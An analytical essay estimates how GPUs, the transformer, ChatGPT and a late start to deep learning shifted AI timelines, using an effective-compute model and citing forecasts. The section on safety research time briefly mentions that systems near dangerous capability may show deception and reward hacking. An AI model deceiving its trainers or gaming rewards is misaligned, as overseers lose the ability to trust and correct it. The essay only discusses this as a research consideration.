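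A common rule for using compute efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish, calculates that a million words supports a model with only about 100,000 parameters. Training takes around six operations per parameter per token, so training this model on two million tokens would need about $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ operations. A supercomputer of the late 1970s, at 100 million operations per second, could have finished in a little over three hours. For language, then, the supply of text was a much tighter limit than compute, which counts against the claim that hardware was the main constraint.

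MIT FutureTech replies that large digital collections also depend on better hardware, because they need cheap storage, personal computers, an internet full of people writing, and software that can read scanned pages. That explains why the text became nearly free, but people with enough money could have had it typed. At about six bytes per word, 40 gigabytes is nearly 7 billion words. A typist who copies 60 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year produces 7.2 million words, so the job would take about 930 typists one year. At \$50,000 each, that is \$46 million, far less than the supercomputer contract.

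The books and newspapers to copy from certainly existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and they expect to find more than a trillion. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained another, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens from between 1700 and 1913. They compared both with the largest version of GPT-2 on multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 25%:

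| | talkie | TypewriterLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.2 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Easy science questions | 55.8% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| Hard science questions | 35.6% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 49.8% | 36.1% | 48.8% |

So text that was already on paper in 1930 is enough to train a model that does better than GPT-2 on these tests. But talkie used about 20 times as much compute as GPT-2, and BlueGene/L at 25% would have needed nine years to train talkie. Part of the inefficiency comes from scanning errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from old texts transcribed by ordinary scanning software as from the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%, and having typists transcribe the texts would have avoided most of the problem.

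### Modern methods on a network from 1989

LeCun's 1989 network is a cleaner test of what researchers could have achieved on old hardware. Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022 and described the results in *Deep Neural Nets*, an invited post for a machine learning conference. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, while the original took three days on a Sun workstation.

The 1989 images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same 16-by-16 size and used the same numbers of them, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Then he added modern methods one after another:

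| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| Original network, original images | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 |
| With a modern loss function | 87 |
| And a modern way of choosing each training step | 72 |
| And training images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
| And dropout, with a simpler function in each neuron | 32 |
| Karpathy's copy with 50,000 training images | 54 |
| All the modern methods with 50,000 training images | 24 |

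Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them. Dropout and the shifted images both made the network less likely to memorise its training examples, but they also required more passes through the data, which would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to almost twelve.

Modern methods therefore removed about 60% of the errors with the same number of images and hardly any change to the network, and the improved version would still have been practical in 1989. Extra images alone removed about a third. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the copy made 20 fewer errors than the original before Karpathy had improved anything, and because he judged each change by its score on the test images, which tends to overstate the final improvement.

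After that he ran out of easy improvements. A miniature transformer of about the same size did worse than the old design, and residual connections and several other recent ideas help mainly in much larger networks. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that algorithms, data, hardware and software all had to improve together, and that "no one of them is winning too much". A test on tiny pictures of digits can't show whether the same balance holds for language models.

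### Why a possible model can go undiscovered

Dropout would have run on LeCun's workstation in 1989, but Hinton's group published it only in 2012. Somebody could have trained GPT-2 about 14 years before OpenAI did. Part of that delay comes from the cost of failed experiments, which calculations like Dynomight's leave out.

Suppose the search for a working recipe takes $k$ times as much compute as the final run. MIT FutureTech's prices imply that the cost of a given calculation halved about every 1.7 years between 1946 and 2012. On a fixed budget, the whole search therefore becomes affordable

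$$1.7 \times \log_2 k$$

years after the final run does. If $k$ is 100, the wait is about 11 years. A funder could avoid the wait by spending 100 times as much, but would need a very good reason.

Searching with small experiments takes less computing time. A hundred full attempts at GPT-2 would have occupied BlueGene/L for 45 years, while a hundred attempts, each with a hundredth of the compute, would have taken 165 days in total. But small runs are useful only if they indicate how a large one will turn out, and in 2005 nobody had shown that they did for language models.

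More computing power lets researchers run more experiments as well as train larger models. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI agent working for Karpathy ran 700 experiments on training a small language model in two days. At three days each, 700 training runs of the 1989 network would have taken almost six years on LeCun's workstation.

Dynomight thinks the delay happened because nobody knew how much there was to gain. The Romans never explored the Atlantic, but they might have learned to build better ships if they had found a chest of gold labelled as coming from an island in the middle of it. When the United States decided in 1961 to land on the moon, engineers understood the physics well enough to plan a route and estimate the cost. Researchers in 2000 didn't know how to make language models much better, what it would cost or how good the results might be, so they proceeded in small steps.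 Each good result drew in more people and money, and cheaper compute sped up the cycle.

Dynomight tests this with a thought experiment in which civilisation collapses and, a thousand years later, our descendants have rebuilt the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that $10^{21}$ FLOPs and a huge amount of text are enough to train a useful one. Dynomight thinks they would build it sooner than we did. That seems likely, since knowing this would justify hiring typists to enter the text and using the supercomputer time. They would still have to find an algorithm, but they would know when to keep trying.

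The essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, describes the same problem as a catch-22. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive prototypes on existing supercomputers years earlier and used them to attract funding. But they couldn't find those techniques without first running many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers. People with almost no funding could afford those failures only once a single graphics card was enough to run the experiments.

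The early comparisons were also biased against neural networks. When data and compute are scarce, a program with expert knowledge built in usually beats a general method that has to learn everything. The general method then looks useless and researchers abandon it, even if it would win with a thousand times more data. On this view, the field had plenty of ideas but lacked the results that would have shown which were good.

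Google's translation models fit this account well. In 2007 the company had trillions of words, large computer clusters and a product that needed better language models. It used these resources to count word sequences, which gave an immediate improvement, and it had no comparable evidence that a neural network would do better.

gwern goes further and maintains that no alternative history has neural networks succeeding decades early. If someone had introduced backpropagation in the 1950s, there would have been little to use it on, and earlier convolutional networks would have sped things up only slightly. This is convincing for anything on the scale of AlexNet or GPT-2. It is less convincing for small networks. Karpathy's improvements worked on a 1989 workstation, and if LeCun had known them, the network would have made less than half as many errors. A better result in 1989 might have attracted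 more students and more money during the years when the field was shrinking.

The number of researchers working on neural networks also mattered. Neither training on shifted images nor dropout needed a fast chip, and 50 groups with workstations would probably have found these methods sooner than five. Cheap compute was the most reliable way to attract more groups, but a funder who believed in neural networks could have paid for some of them in 1990.

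## How many years a different history would have moved advanced AI

We can convert a lost idea or a slower chip into years of delay by asking how long ordinary growth would have taken to make up for it. For example, if compute doubles every year, a method that needs four times as much compute reaches the same result two years later.

### A model of effective compute

Suppose that the capability of an AI system depends only on its effective compute, which is

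$$E = H \times S \times A.$$

$H$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, $S$ is the money spent on the training run and $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms. A laboratory gains as much from halving the operations it needs as from doubling its budget. Epoch AI uses the term "effective compute" in the same way, and some forecasters use it to predict when future systems will arrive. The AI Futures Model, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises, estimates how much effective compute an AI would need before the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

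If effective compute grows $r$-fold a year, it grows $r^t$-fold in $t$ years. A loss by a factor of $g$ therefore causes a delay of

$$t = \frac{\ln g}{\ln r} \text{ years}.$$

The answer depends heavily on $r$, which has changed a lot. MIT FutureTech uses 1.5-fold a year for 1946 to 2012, which probably refers to growth in the compute that models used. Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1-fold for recent years. Both rates leave out algorithmic progress, so they understate the growth of effective compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that better algorithms and data now cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Together with fivefold growth in training compute, that would make $r$ about 50.

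The table gives the delay in years at each rate. The GPU figures are based on disputed estimates of how much faster GPUs were than CPUs, and the transformer figures on estimates of the transformer's advantage over a plain LSTM at the compute available in 2017 and 2023.

| What history loses | 1.5-fold growth | 4.1-fold growth | 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, if 2.5 times as fast as CPUs | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
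| GPUs, if 4 times as fast | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| GPUs, if 70 times as fast | 10.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| The transformer's 77-fold gain (2017) | 10.7 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| The transformer's 352-fold gain (2023) | 14.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The first column applies to GPUs, because researchers adopted them before the recent boom. The fairest estimate of their advantage for neural networks around 2010 is three or four times, which gives a delay of roughly three years. The middle column is a better guide for the transformer.

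The last column is misleading for the transformer, although it looks more complete than the others. According to Gundlach and colleagues, transformers seem to become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM simply because developers train them with more compute. A world without the transformer wouldn't have had that part of software progress, so the full 50-fold rate would overstate how fast it would recover.

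The middle column also assumes that budgets would have kept growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold, which together give growth in compute of about 5.2-fold a year. Most of the recent growth in compute has therefore come from spending. With flat budgets and only the chips improving, making up for a 77-fold loss would have taken 10.9 years, about as long as at the old rate.

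### Why the table is not a forecast

The formula treats a loss as permanent and assumes nobody finds a partial replacement. Without the transformer, researchers in 2017 could have turned to LSTMs with attention or to Facebook's convolutional network. If the transformer's advantage over these had been fivefold rather than 77-fold, the delay would have been 1.1 years instead of 3.1.

A plain LSTM would also have fallen further behind the transformer over time. If the transformer's advantage grows by 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold, the delay gets about four months longer every year. But if researchers had found the transformer late, they would have made up the loss all at once. Forethought points out that an algorithm that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if found later, when developers had more compute.

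If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2020, but companies had still bought chips at the pace they did, the delay to advanced AI would have been close to zero. Developers could have switched designs and caught up almost as soon as they learned how to train the new networks.

It is doubtful that they would have bought as many chips, though, without the transformer's results to encourage them. If compute had grown only 1.5-fold a year during those three years, it would have gained what the real world gained in about ten months. The remaining shortfall, for a slow period of $d$ years, is

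$$d\left(1 - \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 4.1}\right) \approx 0.71\,d.$$

For a three-year wait, that comes to 2.1 years. So finding the transformer in 2020 would have delayed advanced AI by between almost nothing and about two years, depending on how much of the growth in spending required the transformer's results. The delay could have been longer if the later boom had been weaker than the real one.

Losing one idea can also delay others. In mid-2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, tried to train an LSTM language model using people's ratings of its output. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became part of ChatGPT. But Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, alongside GPT-2. If the first attempt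 failed because it used an LSTM, which is uncertain, then a later transformer would have delayed RLHF too.

Separate delays shouldn't simply be added together. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual improvements since the LSTM in small models. Those gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold in the same models. At the recent growth rate, the individual delays would add up to 2.2 years, but losing all the improvements at once would cause a delay of 1.5 years.

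### Catching up after a late start

The same reasoning applies to deep learning as a whole. Its breakthrough might have come in 2017 instead of 2012 if, say, Fei-Fei Li had given up on ImageNet and speech researchers had been slow to take the lead. With computation per dollar growing 1.5-fold a year, a fixed budget would have bought 7.6 times as much computation in 2017 as in 2012. A student with two gaming cards could then have trained a much larger network than AlexNet or tried many more designs.

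The first results would therefore have been more impressive, and would probably have attracted researchers and money faster. If growth after 2017 had matched the real growth after 2012, a five-year late start would have left the field 3.6 years behind. Catching up completely would have required faster growth. Compute in 2017 would have been about 150 times lower than it really was, and growing tenfold a year would have closed the gap in 5.6 years.

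Tenfold growth is easy to imagine at first, since a large technology company could have raised AlexNet's budget a thousandfold without much risk. It gets harder once a training run needs its own power supply, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Even after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew only about sixfold in 2023, and it has grown more slowly since. A field that started late could therefore probably make up much of the delay while its models were small, but less of it later.

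The supply of experienced researchers would have been another limit. The students who learned to train neural networks after 2012 staffed the later boom, and companies can't train experienced researchers in a few months, however much they spend. Chipmakers would also have had less reason to add features for AI before 2017, and adding them later would have taken a few years.

### Whether a late start leaves less time for safety research

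If deep learning starts five years later and advanced AI is delayed by less than that, people have less time to study neural networks. Christiano makes a similar argument against slowing AI down by withholding useful methods. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, because only these will show interesting forms of deception or of reward hacking (earning high scores in ways the trainers didn't intend). Slower scaling now would also mean faster scaling later, from a lower level of spending. He would much rather have the training runs for transformative AI cost \$10 billion than \$1 billion, because a rich company can decide to spend ten times as much as \$1 billion and so skip more than a year and a half of growth at the recent rate.

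But a late start also gives everyone more time in total. With the figures above, starting five years later delays advanced AI by 3.6 years and shortens the deep learning era by 1.4 years. This is a net gain for safety if a year of safety work before the breakthrough is worth more than about 29% of a year after it. Early work could be worth much less than that if nobody yet knows what advanced AI will look like.

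But the 1.4 lost years would come from the beginning of the era, when networks were weakest. By Christiano's reasoning, those years matter least. The time researchers have with systems close to the dangerous level matters more. Going from 1% of the necessary compute to all of it takes 3.3 years at 4.1-fold annual growth and two years at tenfold growth. A late start is a serious problem for safety research mainly if the field is still catching up at the end. If it has caught up by then, the world has lost five years of experience with neural networks and gained no extra time.

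Christiano thinks these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF, a weaker claim than that any delay is harmful. His argument also concerns decisions about methods that already exist. Whether it holds for a breakthrough in 2012 or 2017 depends on how hard the field would have rushed afterwards, which nobody can measure.

### ChatGPT and OpenAI

A single release can change the pace of a field even if it contains little new science. Dynomight argues that a demonstration reveals more than the technical details do, because other companies learn that the result is possible and immediately invest more. The obvious example is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Christiano debated the launch's effect with Oliver Habryka, a critic of the RLHF work, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

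Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly \$10 billion of extra investment into AI and had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He put total AI investment in 2023 at roughly \$200–500 billion, which made the increase 2–5%. Christiano found that plausible and estimated that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The simple model gives a similar result, with a 2–5% increase in effective compute saving 0.7 to 1.8 weeks at 4.1-fold annual growth.

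Christiano's overall estimate was that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does, and saw a small chance of a much larger effect on competition. For Habryka's estimate to be right, ChatGPT would have had to raise effective compute by roughly 24–54%.

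They disagreed more about what would have replaced it. Christiano thought ChatGPT made such an impression because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought they would have noticed by the time GPT-4 was released, and that ChatGPT's chat format and ease of access mattered more than RLHF. Habryka answered that Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had its own RLHF programme, and that many of the same people worked there. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved badly in early 2023, Habryka took it as evidence that companies couldn't make a good product without RLHF. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

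Chip sales grew by much more than 2–5% in 2023, which seems to favour Habryka, but the surge also followed GPT-4 and the arrival of Nvidia's H100, which Nvidia had finished designing before ChatGPT's release. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush by itself, ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by roughly 15 weeks at most, and in fact by less, because companies would have kept investing during those weeks. That makes the top of Habryka's range look too high, unless the public would have ignored GPT-4 without ChatGPT.

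The effect of OpenAI as an organisation is harder to assess. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had affected investment more than ChatGPT did, but found the effect of OpenAI's existence hard to separate from everything else. Google had also trained large language models but at first chose not to scale them up aggressively. If the rapid growth in spending had begun two years later without OpenAI, the same formula gives a final delay of about 1.4 years. The two years are an assumption, and Google might have scaled up sooner or a new company might have taken OpenAI's place.

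Christiano attributed the disagreement to a general difference in outlook. He tends to think that fundamentals decide the pace of a technology, while Habryka sees more room for chance. Christiano objected that if ChatGPT had such a large effect, then the effects of OpenAI, Google's leaders, Microsoft's money and good GPUs would add up to far more than the total that needed explaining. Part of this objection fails, as he later admitted, because independent effects partly cancel out. A hundred events that each move investment up or down by \$10 billion typically move it by only \$100 billion in total. Similarly, a hundred accidents that each speed up or delay advanced AI by four weeks would typically shift its date by 40 weeks. History can therefore depend quite heavily on chance even if hardly any single event matters much.

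### How these shifts compare with current forecasts

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do, at 50% by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects full AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

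Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a stricter test than minimal AGI. The system must beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when most of its members would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, was 2047.

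Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, falls in between, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated him, puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI researchers could keep making rapid progress with a fixed supply of chips. In the model's terms, Kokotajlo thinks $A$ could rise enormously while $H$ and $S$ stay constant.

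The middle half of the experts' forecast spans 26 years. At the recent growth rate, permanently losing the transformer would delay advanced AI by 3.1 years, and losing ChatGPT would delay it by a few weeks. Forecasters also revise their dates by more than most of the shifts in the table. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes going from expecting superintelligence to take "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030, with most of that change happening within three months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that forecasters generally moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025 and closer again in early 2026.

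A three-year delay would move the whole range of forecast dates from 2039–2065 to 2042–2068, which could matter a great deal to people preparing for advanced AI. But knowing exactly how much the transformer or the GPU sped up progress would do little to settle when advanced AI will arrive, because forecasters disagree far more about how much effective compute it needs and whether compute is enough.

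### What happens if fast growth ends

At 4.1-fold growth a year, compute would increase by a factor of about $10^{16}$ over the 26 years between the experts' dates of 2039 and 2065. But MIT FutureTech calculates that, on present trends, spending on the largest training runs would exceed the world's annual output by 2040. Growth in spending must therefore slow at some point, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

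A permanent loss of efficiency would delay advanced AI by longer if growth in effective compute slowed. Suppose advanced AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year for five more years and 1.5-fold a year after that. Advanced AI then arrives in 4.9 years, just before the slowdown. If algorithms were ten times less efficient, it would take 10.3 years. That is a delay of 5.4 years, compared with 1.6 years if the faster growth had continued.

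A late start, by contrast, matters less the further off advanced AI is. Once spending has reached the most that companies can afford, early and late starters have the same budget and, if chips improve at the same rate in both histories, the same hardware. The late starter is then behind only in ideas and skills. If advanced AI comes well after that point, a breakthrough in 2017 rather than 2012 might hardly change its date.

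Some conclusions hold at either growth rate. Doubling the estimated loss of progress adds only half a year to the delay at 4.1-fold growth and 1.7 years at 1.5-fold, so errors in the estimate of the transformer's 77-fold gain matter less than errors in the growth rate. A 2–5% rise in investment brings advanced AI forward by at most about six weeks, even at the slower rate. A late start delays advanced AI by less than the length of the late start, as long as chips keep improving in the meantime and later growth is at least as fast as it really was. The individual figures in the table are much less certain, because each depends on a growth rate that would have been different in the history it describes.
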